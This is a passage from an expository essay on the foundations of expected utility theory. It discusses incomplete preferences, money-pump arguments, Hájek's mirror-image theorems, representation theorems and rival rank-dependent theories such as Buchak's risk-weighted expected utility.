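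Dividing states can also cause trouble for agents without probabilities. The Laplace Rule, which Gustafsson discusses in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives equal probability to every state for which the agent has no probability. A cook who lists an egg's possible states as "good" and "rotten" gives each 1/2. If the cook splits "rotten" into "slightly rotten" and "very rotten", the probability that the egg is good falls to 1/3. Other rules for decisions under ignorance have this problem too. An agent that already has probabilities avoids it, because dividing a state also divides its probability.

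The choice of outcomes affects whether a theory counts as a rival. Schwarz would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the restrictions on the utility function instead. A model might then specify how the value of money varies with what else the agent could have won. He notes that Richard Pettigrew has rewritten one prominent rival, Lara Buchak's theory, in this form. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, consider it hopelessly impractical to model regret in this way. Schwarz allows that they may be right, and that for some purposes it may be easier to define utility over material goods and change the rule. If outcomes may include anything, EU theory and such a rival disagree partly about whether to record the agent's attitude to risk in the utility function or in the rule.

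The need to fix the list in advance therefore limits the derivations but doesn't refute the norm. The theorems still apply where people agree on what the outcomes are and have thought of most of the possibilities, as with roulette or fire insurance. *Making decisions in large worlds* argues that outside small worlds we need to look beyond Bayesian decision theory. That may well be right, but the case of the cautious walker shows that the obvious alternatives can do worse there.

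The limit is a bigger problem for EU theory's claim to be a universal standard of rationality. Defenders who use the derivations to call Allais's answers irrational must first show that regret and disappointment do not belong in the outcomes. If they include these feelings, they can keep the axioms but can no longer call the answers irrational.

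## Whether an agent must be able to compare everything

A person can know what the outcomes are and still be unable to rank them. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, describe Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. The artist's life offers a creative outlet and no boss, while the banker's offers financial security and travel. Neither life seems better for her overall. They don't seem exactly equal either, because adding $1,000 to one salary would not settle which life is better.

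EU theory has no place for this attitude, because it requires completeness.

### Gaps in preference

Patricia prefers the artist's job with an extra $1,000 (A+) to the same job without it (A), but has no preference between the banker's job (B) and either of them. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B, because A+ is better than something just as good as B. She doesn't, so she must have a gap in her preferences. Hare's *Take the sugar* calls such an attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the same test, and points out that having several aims does not by itself create gaps. For example, a shopper who likes both apples and oranges may still rank every basket of fruit.

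The test relies on transitivity. The coffee drinker who notices two extra lumps of sugar but not one gives the same pattern of answers as Patricia. We could record this pattern as two gaps in preference or as indifference that is not transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness, and conclude that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

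Patricia has to take some job, but the one she takes need not show what she prefers, because she may just pick one. Suppose she swaps the artist's job for the banker's, later swaps back, and then turns down an unexpected offer of the banker's job with $1,000 more. An indifferent person would have accepted it. Surveys that force an answer hide this difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that the preference data used to train AI systems generally force answers in this way, and that this can make a fully rational person look only partly rational.

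### Where the derivations assume completeness

Completeness is an axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and part of P1 in Savage's. The Dutch book argument assumes that each bet has a single fair price, which, according to Wakker and Zank, "comes down to completeness of preference and continuity".

Wald's theorem needs completeness to put every outcome in its table on one scale of utility, and that single scale is why its weights form a prior. Suppose the farmer likes both apples and carrots but has no exchange rate between them, so no single number measures a harvest. We could give each crop its own column for each farm, making four columns, and the flat boundary would supply four weights. An undominated policy would still maximise a weighted sum. But the weights might make a carrot worth two apples on the normal farm and half an apple on the weird one, and then they couldn't be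 separated into a prior and a utility function.

*Money-Pump Arguments* is the exception, since it argues for completeness before using it to defend the other axioms. This argument is unusually important because EU theory needs completeness and the other four derivations give no reason to accept it.

### A pump that Patricia can decline

Suppose Patricia holds A+. A recruiter offers to swap it for B, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. The recruiter then offers to swap B for A, and again she may accept. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with the job she started with, at $1,000 less.

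Her preferences don't force her to make either swap. She could keep A+, or accept B and stay there. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls such a pump non-forcing and admits that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the recruiter may only exchange one job for another.

Thornley relies on this freedom in arguing that there are no coherence theorems, by which he means theorems showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Dutch books involve sure losses, but they restrict only the agent's degrees of belief. Wald's theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps come closest, but they are arguments with disputable premises, and Thornley thinks an agent with gaps can escape them by never choosing an option worse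 than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, Patricia may give up A+ for B, but then she must refuse A.

He also proves that the rule never makes a foresighted agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turns down X in order to choose later between Y and Z. It would not have done so if both were worse than X. Now suppose Y is worse than X, so that the rule requires Z. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned X down. The proof requires strict preferences to be transitive, but it doesn't require completeness.

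This makes the rule much easier to defend than resolute choice in Allais's tree, where the ticket-holder has to turn down $1 million that it prefers. Patricia only has to remember what she gave up and use that memory to decide between jobs when her preferences don't favor either.

### Gustafsson's case for precaution

Gustafsson offers a second money pump meant to force the loss. It relies on a principle of precaution, which says roughly that one should not pass up an option if doing so could lead, through choices that are not irrational, to something worse and could not lead to anything better.

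He derives the version of this principle that he needs from Patricia's two swaps. Making both is irrational, because she ends up with A when she could have kept A+, which she prefers. If her preferences are rational, at least one of the swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second, B for A, because she has no preference between them and, by tree consequentialism, the A+ she gave up no longer matters. So it must be the first, A+ for B. Whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so accepting B is irrational even if she would go on to refuse A.

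Suppose Patricia has the artist's job at full salary, and the gaps in her preferences remain even when salaries differ by $2,000. The recruiter announces four offers in advance. Once she accepts one, she receives no more.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | artist, $1,000 less | offer 2 | accept |
| 2 | artist, $2,000 less | offer 3 | either |
| 3 | banker, full salary | offer 4 | accept |
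| 4 | banker, $1,000 less | artist, full salary | either |

The verdicts come from working backwards from offer 4, where she can't rank the two jobs and so may take either. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks a worse banker's job without a chance of anything better than the good one, so under precaution she should accept. Offer 2 is then a choice between the artist's job at $2,000 less and the banker's job at full salary, which she can't rank. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks losing $2,000 without a chance of anything she prefers to losing $1,000, so she accepts and pays $1,000 to keep a job she could have kept for free.

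The precaution is the weak point. Suppose Patricia is certain that she will refuse every offer. Refusing the first then gets her the artist's job at full salary, and it is strange to call that irrational because of choices she knows she won't make. Gustafsson considers an agent who is sure how it will break ties. He answers that a habit of breaking ties one way does not make it irrational to break them the other way, so the derivation still holds. This follows from his premises, but a reader could equally take it as a reason to doubt one of them. Perhaps two choices can be irrational together although neither is irrational alone. Gustafsson replies that a requirement on the two choices together could not guide anyone, since there would be no moment at which the agent violated it.

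In an exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson also pointed out that the rule is a version of resolute choice, which his book had already rejected. He argued that after the first swap, the agent has no reason to care that A+ was once available, and that the wish to avoid money pumps can't justify the rule, because complete preferences would avoid them as well. Thornley answered that Gustafsson was arguing about what rationality requires, while he himself only doubted that advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. To support that doubt, he needs to show only that such agents might follow the rule, whether or not they have a reason to.

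That answer doesn't settle the question about the norm, but a similar one is available. By Gustafsson's own account, Patricia does nothing irrational at the second swap if she stays with B. An agent who always breaks ties this way never loses money and never acts against a preference, so it is hard to see why the agent should also have to rank every pair of jobs.

### What the other replies concede

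Some commenters objected that Thornley's claim was true only by definition. They said that theorems about coherence plainly exist, and that any summary of a theorem in English leaves out some assumptions. One of them agreed with Thornley that, more accurately, an agent with complete and transitive preferences risks dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. They still disagreed about whether leaving out the assumptions mattered. Thornley replied that it did, because completeness is a large part of what the theorems were supposed to establish. He seems right, at least where people use the theorems to argue that every capable agent must maximise expected utility.

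John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, gave a similar account in 2024. In his view, none of the classic theorems shows that a powerful agent maximises expected utility in any interesting sense, because they apply to agents with a list of properties that powerful agents do not obviously have. He added that calling a strategy wasteful assumes that some resources matter, such as money or energy, and that he knew of no theorems about agents that are only approximately coherent.

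Wentworth had earlier defended completeness more directly. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to close them. Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and change its topping only if both approve.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

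John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either. Suppose that on half of all evenings they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and on the rest they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. John vetoes the first switch and David the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2. When one switch comes up more often than the other, the friends can give up their vetoes at random, with probabilities chosen so that they eat anchovy as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising a utility function after all.

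The gain is real, but it comes from planning. Two friends who compared whole plans would both favour switching every time, without having to agree on how anchovy compares with pepperoni. Thornley argued that an agent that foresees its trades can reject plans that are worse by all its standards, while one that does not foresee them won't notice that it has lost anything and so has no reason to change. When Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades are coming, Thornley replied that they can assign probabilities to future offers and choose plans accordingly. A designer who expects a short-sighted agent to face particular trades may still do well to fill the gaps in its preferences beforehand, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest.

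Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves theorems that support Thornley's side of the argument. Its agent starts with the still-available plans that its preferences allow, then rules out any that was worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. This rule only breaks ties, but it is enough to avoid both forced and unforced money pumps. The result extends to decision trees with chance events, under conditions that depend on how the agent plans.

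Such an agent might still end up acting as if its preferences were complete, because each refusal limits what it may accept later, and this could close the gaps in its preferences one by one. Petersen responds with the example of a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it was free to go either way at the start. When the agent meets options it had never thought of, its past choices can close some gaps in practice, but some sets of options stay unranked however many choices it faces.

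A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this still closes the gaps, only at the beginning. The geometry behind Wald's theorem partly supports the commenter. If the friends may randomise, any plan that no alternative beats by both their standards maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. An observer who saw only the plan they carried out could therefore describe them as having a single utility function. But like the farmer's prior, the weights may not reflect anything the friends believe or want, and another plan with different weights would have been just as acceptable.

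### An argument without trades

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears defend completeness without using a money-pump argument. Suppose two people could each lead an artist's life or a banker's, and a fair coin decides which.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | first person A, second person B | first person B, second person A |
| Lottery 2 | both A+ | both B |

If A and B are incomparable, every result of Lottery 2 seems incomparable with every result of Lottery 1. Tarsney and colleagues use a principle they call Negative Dominance, which says that one lottery is better than another only if some possible result of the first is at least as good as some possible result of the second. Lottery 2 is therefore not better than Lottery 1. But Lottery 2 gives each person an even chance of A+ or B, while Lottery 1 gives each an even chance of A or B. Lottery 2 is better for both people, so it seems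 better overall. Tarsney and colleagues take this contradiction as a reason to doubt that A and B are incomparable.

This argument could support completeness independently, since it involves no decision tree and no loss to a trader. But it concerns which outcomes are better, and applying it to one person's preferences requires further premises. Tarsney and colleagues also think that a defender of incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, and the theories that do without completeness show how this can be done.

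### Ranking by unanimity

In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He showed that some utility function still respects every preference the agent has, although it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later proved that, with a suitable continuity condition, a whole set $U$ of utility functions captures the preferences exactly:

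$$L \succsim M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x M(x)\,u(x) \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Suppose Patricia has two utility functions. One gives the artist's life 8 and the banker's 5, the other gives them 5 and 8, and both give teaching 6. She can't rank teaching against either of the other careers. But a coin toss between artist and banker has an expected utility of 6.5 on both functions, so she prefers the toss to teaching. She prefers neither career in the toss to teaching, so her preference for the toss violates Negative Dominance.

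Some will find that odd, but the alternative has a drawback too. Suppose one coin toss gives A on heads and B on tails, and another gives B+ (the banker's job with $1,000 more) on heads and A+ on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, Patricia can't rank the two results. But the second toss offers the same chances of the same jobs, each with a higher salary. It is better according to both Unanimity and the principle of stochastic dominance. The latter ranks gambles by how likely they are to give a result at least as good as any given one. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine this kind of conflict in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* and side with stochastic dominance.

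Truman Bewley applied unanimity to beliefs. Suppose the walker with the umbrella thinks the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 at every probability in that range. Leaving it has an expected utility of 6 if the probability is 0.4 and 3 if it is 0.7, so the walker can't rank the two acts. Bewley added that such a person keeps the status quo unless every probability in the range favours a change. One can instead count an act as at least as good as another if *some* probability in the range supports it. This restores completeness but may violate transitivity. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies a more general family of preferences that may violate both completeness and transitivity, and describes the cases between these two rules.

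*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds violations of completeness and transitivity together in its data, so a theory of people's choices may need to drop both assumptions. The paper reports that theories with sets of utilities keep transitivity and drop completeness, that regret theories do the reverse, and that nobody has yet put a theory that drops both into the standard form based on independence.

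In the Dutch book argument, dropping completeness lets the football supporter set buying prices below selling prices. The supporter's prices allowed no guaranteed loss, but they are inconsistent. Selling a "wins or draws" ticket for 65 cents and buying a draw ticket for 25 amounts to selling a win ticket for 40, yet the supporter asks 45 for a win ticket. Once the supporter corrects such prices, each buying price is the lowest expected value of the ticket over some set of probabilities, and each selling price is the highest. This correction still assumes that bets acceptable separately are also acceptable together.

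### Whether the derivations still agree

| Starting point | What gives way | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | some lotteries are unranked | a set of utility functions |
| Savage | some bets are unranked | a partial ranking of events by likelihood |
| Dutch book | buying and selling prices differ | a set of probabilities |
| Wald | no single scale of utility | weights that may mix beliefs with values |
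| Money pumps | the premise of the later arguments | no cycles of strict preference |

The derivations still agree in part. In most of these settings, an agent should not choose an option if another is better by every one of the agent's utility functions and probabilities. The derivations agree less on the details. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) drops completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and gets a set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state. At least one member of the set must consist of an ordinary probability function and utility function, but Nau needs a stronger axiom to ensure that such pairs alone can represent the preferences. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2022) measures gaps in beliefs and gaps in tastes separately, which is useful because either could explain why an agent does not rank two options.

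The norm that remains is much more permissive than EU theory. In Carlsmith's choice between saving one life and a 1% chance of saving a thousand, someone may have one utility function on which saving the thousand is worth a thousand times as much as saving the one, and another on which it is worth only fifty times as much. The gamble has the higher expected utility on the first function but not on the second, so either choice is acceptable.

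Allais's choices can be acceptable too. Let $5 million have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, and suppose an agent has two utility functions, one giving $1 million a utility of 0.8 and the other 0.95. The first favours the gamble in both of Allais's questions and the second favours the million in both, so the agent has no preference in either. It may take the million in one and the gamble in the other, as most people do. It can't *prefer* both of those options, because every utility function in the set satisfies independence. Under unanimity, the popular answers are therefore acceptable from people who give them because they can't decide, but not from people who, like Allais, firmly prefer them.

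## Whether the same kinds of argument support rival theories

Yudkowsky claims that no rival to EU theory is supported by a comparable family of theorems. If he is wrong, the agreement of the derivations is a weak reason to prefer EU theory, because a rival could claim the same kind of support. Alan Hájek asked a similar question about belief in *Arguments For—Or Against—Probabilism?* (2008). He took four arguments that people's confidence should obey the laws of probability, and found that arguments of the same form lead to the opposite conclusion.

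### Mirror-image theorems

The four arguments, which use Dutch books, representation theorems, calibration and accuracy, all conclude that a rational person's confidence obeys the laws of probability. Each begins with a theorem that if someone's confidence breaks these laws, then something exists that counts against them, such as a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Hájek objects that each theorem has a mirror image that supports breaking the laws equally well.

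A Czech book, Hájek's counterpart to the Dutch book, is a set of bets that the agent considers fair and that together guarantee a gain. The football supporter's prices (40 cents for a win, 30 for a draw and 60 for "wins or draws") allow both a Dutch book and a Czech book, since reversing the bookmaker's trades turns the sure loss into a sure gain. A supporter who prices the combined ticket at 70 cents, as the laws of probability require, can't be sure of losing or gaining anything from fair bets. So the prospect of a sure gain seems to be as good a reason to break the laws as the threat of a sure loss is to obey them.

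Hájek's repair is to consider all the bets that an agent regards as fair or better, since nobody sensible turns down a bargain.

| Trades | Result, whatever the score | Supporter who prices "wins or draws" at 60¢ | Supporter who prices it at 70¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell win at 40¢ and draw at 30¢, buy "wins or draws" at 60¢ | +10¢ | accepts | accepts |
| Buy win at 40¢ and draw at 30¢, sell "wins or draws" at 60¢ | −10¢ | accepts | refuses |

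The lawful supporter now makes the sure gain too, because 60 cents is a good price for a ticket worth 70. Only the other supporter is exposed to the sure loss. In general, if an agent's prices obey the laws, every bet it accepts has an expected value of at least zero by its own probabilities. Any bundle of such bets also has an expected value of at least zero, so it can't guarantee a loss.

Hájek concludes that the other three arguments are also invalid as formulated, and that each needs some further consideration to break the tie. The accuracy argument illustrates what is missing. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the supporter's penalty is the squared distance between their confidence and the truth, summed over the three statements.

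| Confidence in a win, a draw, and "wins or draws" | Penalty if they win | Penalty if they draw | Penalty if they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 60% | 0.610 | 0.810 | 0.610 |
| 36.7%, 26.7%, 63.4% | 0.606 | 0.806 | 0.608 |
| 37%, 27%, 63% | 0.607 | 0.807 | 0.607 |

The numbers 36.7, 26.7 and 63.4 satisfy the laws and do better than the supporter's own numbers whatever the result. An advocate of accuracy takes this as the supporter's reason to change. But 37, 27 and 63 also do better whatever the result, and they break the laws, since 37 and 27 add up to 64. To favor the lawful numbers, we also need to know that no other numbers do better than *lawful* ones whatever the result. This is true with squared penalties. People with lawful confidence expect, by their own probabilities, a smaller penalty from their own numbers than from any others, so no other numbers can do better in every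 case.

The calibration argument has the same gap. A person is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of the statements they believe with 60% confidence are true. Showing that some set of probabilities would be better calibrated than a person's present confidence does not show that only probabilities would be better calibrated.

### From theorem to norm

It is easy to construct a rival representation of the preferences that a representation theorem describes as maximising expected utility. The walker prefers taking the umbrella, and we described this with a 0.6 probability of rain, a 0.4 probability of no rain and expected utilities of 5 and 4. We could equally say that the walker has confidence 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain, and weights each utility by the square root of the confidence. The totals are still 5 and 4. The walker satisfies the same axioms, but on this description the walker's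 confidence violates the laws of probability and the walker does not maximise expected utility.

Christensen (2001) writes in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* that "a theorem is not an argument." The usual argument also needs a premise he calls Representation Accuracy, which says that people really have the probabilities and utilities that fit their preferences. He thinks this is implausible because beliefs do more than guide choices. For example, someone who becomes more confident that there is an intruder in the house also becomes more afraid. A description of a person's beliefs might fit every choice they make but fit their fears badly, and then it is hard to see why the choices alone should settle what they believe.

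Christensen replaces the premise with a norm. Someone who is more confident in B than in A ought to prefer receiving a prize if B happens to receiving the same prize if A happens. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Meacham and Weisberg reply that this does not restore the argument. Take a person whose confidence obeys the laws, and replace each probability $p$ below 1 by

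$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1-p} - 2.$$

The function $f$ turns 0, 0.5 and 0.9 into −1, 0 and 8, and they set $f(1)$ to infinity. The new numbers are not probabilities, but they come in the same order, so they fit the same preferences over prizes. Christensen could answer that the two scales describe one state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe one temperature. According to Meacham and Weisberg, that answer requires a coarse view of degrees of belief.

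The same problem affects the other half of EU theory. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking a glass of old single malt, but pours it down the sink. If Jones's behaviour as a whole fits the utilities of some imaginary puritan, it violates none of the axioms. An advocate of EU theory would want to say that Jones has made a mistake, but the theorem provides no grounds for saying so.

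One can retreat to the claim that people ought to choose *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this only repeats that people ought to satisfy the axioms, which makes the theorem irrelevant. Their objection is a little harsh, because a person may find the axioms more convincing than the formula. But they are right that a representation theorem for expected utility theory cannot by itself settle a dispute with a rival theory. That dispute depends on which theory's axioms are requirements of rationality.

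Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) avoids the gap by starting from probabilities and utilities and taking dominance as the most basic requirement on preference. In ordinary cases, his theory can be made to agree with EU theory. But dominance alone can't single out EU theory, because some rival theories satisfy dominance too.

### Theorems for rank-dependent theories

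According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advocates of rival theories sometimes answer the case for EU theory with their own representation theorems, built on supposedly more intuitive axioms. In *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, Köbberling and Wakker (2003) use one technique to derive EU theory, a rival called Choquet expected utility, and a modern version of prospect theory, which psychologists developed.

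EU theory and Choquet expected utility have almost identical axioms. Both require that preferences are complete and transitive, that improving an act's outcomes never makes it worse, and that two technical conditions hold. The remaining axiom, tradeoff consistency, requires that measurements of how much better one outcome is than another do not conflict between states. EU theory applies this axiom to all acts, while Choquet expected utility applies it only to measurements that use acts which order the states alike. In such a group, for example, no act does better in rain than in sunshine if another does better in sunshine than in rain.

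Restricting the axiom lets a state count for more when it brings an act's worst outcome than when it brings the best. This is the idea behind all *rank-dependent* theories, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. In Ellsberg's urn, for instance, an agent may give a weight of 1/3 to red, 1/4 to black and 1/4 to yellow, but 2/3 to "black or yellow" and 7/12 to "red or yellow". These weights are not additive, and they fit the popular bets. Among acts that order the states alike, a rank-dependent agent chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. Taking the umbrella and leaving it are two such acts, so we could not infer from the walker's choice between them which theory the walker follows.

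This weakens the suggestion that the derivations of EU theory have uncovered a common core. The technique works for the rival theory too, and the two theories differ only in how widely the central axiom applies. Someone who finds it obvious that the axiom should apply to all acts has a reason to prefer EU theory, but that reason is no stronger because many proofs use the axiom.

### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

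The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rank-dependent theory as a norm. As Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, it is formally identical to one that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982 as a description of how people choose. Order an act's outcomes from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, and let $P_i$ be the probability of getting $x_i$ or something better. The act's risk-weighted expected utility is

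$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big].$$

The agent starts from the utility it is sure to get, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a risk function $r$ of the chance of getting at least that much. This function rises continuously from 0 to 1. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, uncertain improvements count for less than they do in expected utility, so the agent is cautious.

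Her model of Allais's choices, which Thoma and Weisberg set out, assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning $1 million and 2 to winning $5 million. With $r(p) = p^2$, the model gives these results:

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
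| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 |

An expected utility maximiser with these utilities gambles on $5 million both times. Buchak's agent takes the certain million in the first question and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, as most people do. Because the function squares probabilities, going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.0199 to the weight of the first million, whereas going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

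EU theory is the special case of Buchak's theory in which $r(p) = p$, so her theory permits every preference that EU theory permits and many more, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) notes. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, likewise describes her as agreeing that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preferences but denying that it is necessary. Every expected utility maximiser satisfies Buchak's axioms, so a successful derivation of EU theory also shows that rational people satisfy them. Agreement among derivations can therefore favour EU theory over her theory only if it supports the extra claim that $r(p)$ must equal $p$.

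Few of the five derivations give that claim much separate support. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives it from the independence axiom, and Savage's derives it from the sure-thing principle. These two premises are closely related, and they are the ones Buchak rejects. Wald's theorem assumes that an even chance of 10 apples or none is worth 5 apples.

Without that assumption, the farm example suits her theory better. The farmer's cautious plan yields 4 apples on the normal farm and 2 on the weird one. No plan that avoids the coin dominates it, but no expected utility maximiser would choose it. Suppose the farmer uses $r(p) = p^2$ and gives the normal farm a probability of 0.4. The cautious plan then scores 2 + 0.16 × 2 = 2.32, which is more than planting apples (0.16 × 10 = 1.6), planting carrots (0.36 × 5 = 1.8) or tossing a fair coin between them (1.45).

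A Dutch book argument doesn't establish the claim either, because Buchak's agent has no single price for a bet. If utility equals money, an agent that squares probabilities will pay at most 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, but wants at least 75 cents to sell one it does not own. It can lose for certain if it considers each trade in isolation. For example, if it owns a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails, it might sell each for 26 cents, giving up a sure dollar for 52 cents. But an agent that considers everything it holds will refuse, because selling one ticket would replace a sure dollar with a gamble it values at 51 cents. Whether it has to consider trades in isolation is the old dispute about the package principle.

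Money pumps give the extra claim some support for readers who accept tree consequentialism. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a 2026 essay, reports a related argument by Brian Weatherson that doesn't rely on exploitation. Weatherson considers problems with only one real choice and requires that whatever it is rational to plan to do there also be rational to do when the time comes. He argues that this forces the risk function to be $r(p) = p$. According to the essay, he grants that an agent who violates the requirement suffers no sure loss, only an alleged inconsistency. A defender of Buchak can answer that the plan was part of a larger gamble, so the two judgments are about different things.

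Thoma and Weisberg also object that the theory has trouble accounting for Allais's choices even by its own rules. An outcome such as "$1 million" is itself a gamble, because its value depends on how life goes afterwards. Dividing it into finer outcomes doesn't change expected utility, but it can change risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose each prize turns out 0.2 better or 0.2 worse than expected, with equal probability. The certain million is now worth 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.9 to Buchak's agent, and the rival gamble is worth about 0.91, so the agent takes the gamble. It still prefers the 10% chance of $5 million in the second question, so it no longer makes Allais's choices. With these utilities and this risk function, the theory yields those choices only if the variations in value are smaller than about 0.1.

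One can choose other numbers that restore the pattern, and Buchak defended her treatment of both Allais's choices and Dutch books in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). But the problem is a real disadvantage of her theory, because her agent has to include everything it cares about in its descriptions of outcomes before it can safely apply the formula. An expected utility maximiser can use less detailed descriptions.

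### The convergence argument in reverse

*On The Independence Axiom*, by Ihor Kendiukhov, uses the convergence argument against EU theory. Besides Quiggin's theory, it cites three others that relax the independence axiom: Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory; quadratic utility, which lets the value of a lottery depend on products of probabilities; and a family of theories based on *betweenness*, the rule that if two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good.

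Kendiukhov's inference that the axiom is too strong has to pass the same tests as the original argument. One test is whether a common cause explains the agreement, and Allais's well-known work in the early 1950s is a likely one. Fishburn (1988) writes in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* that this work did much to make people aware that reasoned judgments often violate the assumptions of expected utility. Theorists who set out to accommodate the same choices do not each provide separate evidence against the axiom that forbids them.

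Logic forces some of the agreement too. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, anyone who wants a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries that differs from EU theory has to drop independence. A list of rival theories that keep the other three axioms will therefore include only theories that drop independence. Theorists with other concerns have given up other axioms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, infinite values conflict with continuity, and theories of incomplete preference give up completeness.

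The theories also disagree about what should replace it. Suppose Buchak's cautious agent can have either a utility of 1 for certain or a 50% chance of a utility of 4 and otherwise 0. With $r(p) = p^2$ it is indifferent, since 0.25 × 4 = 1. A coin toss between the two options gives it at least 1 with probability 0.75 and 4 with probability 0.25, which is worth 0.5625 + 0.0625 × 3 = 0.75. The agent therefore finds the mixture worse than either option, which violates betweenness. So these theories agree only about what to reject, and they cannot all be right as requirements of rationality.

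A commenter objected that Quiggin's theory and cumulative prospect theory describe how people behave, so they are poor evidence about how people should behave. Kendiukhov answered that he was pointing to a pattern across research programmes, whatever the purpose of each. That doesn't meet the objection, because if a theory drops independence to fit people's choices, its success confirms that people violate the axiom, which both sides already accept. Eddie Dekel proposed a betweenness theory in 1986. His 2010 paper with Barton Lipman, *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, argues that the goal of positive economic theory, which describes behaviour instead of recommending it, is to provide predictions and understanding. Buchak's theory is the clear exception in this group, because she defends rank dependence as a norm.

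Kendiukhov's other two examples are ergodicity economics and updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy from the standpoint it had before making any observations. His sequel, *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, weakens both examples. It acknowledges that the growth-rate rules of ergodicity economics coincide with EU theory within any one fixed environment, and it says that updateless decision theory used expected utility as a placeholder without deriving it. An updateless agent can take into account what might have happened and still rank its policies by expected utility.

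The reversed argument is therefore weak, but mostly for reasons that also weaken the original. If the critics' agreement is weaker evidence because Allais influenced them all, then so is the agreement of EU theory's defenders, since many of them learned from von Neumann and Morgenstern or from Savage.

### How long people have looked

EU theory may have more theorems because theorists have spent more time looking for them. In 1988, Fishburn described expected utility as the leading model of rational choice under uncertainty and said it had profoundly influenced economics, risk assessment and statistics over the previous 35 years. Most of its risk-sensitive rivals were new then. If ten times as much work has gone into EU theory, and it has five derivations while a rival has two, the rival has more derivations per hour of work.

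For representation theorems, this explanation is plausible. Once theorists took rank dependence seriously, axioms for it followed, and Köbberling and Wakker axiomatised EU theory and two competitors with a single method. Minor variations are also quick to analyse. Easwaran modifies Buchak's risk function so that the worst outcome can take priority over all the others, and finds that the new rule satisfies all but two of her axioms. Theorists can often start with a rule for ranking gambles and work back to conditions that characterise it, so a long list of such results mainly shows that people have been interested in the rule.

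Uniqueness results are different because they exclude rivals that meet the same conditions. Any ranking that meets Hammond's conditions on choice in decision trees must satisfy independence, so further work cannot produce a rank-dependent ranking that meets them and violates the axiom. If theorists proved several results like this from premises that critics of EU theory also accepted, the effort spent finding them would not explain their agreement. So far, the critics have usually been able to name the premise they reject.

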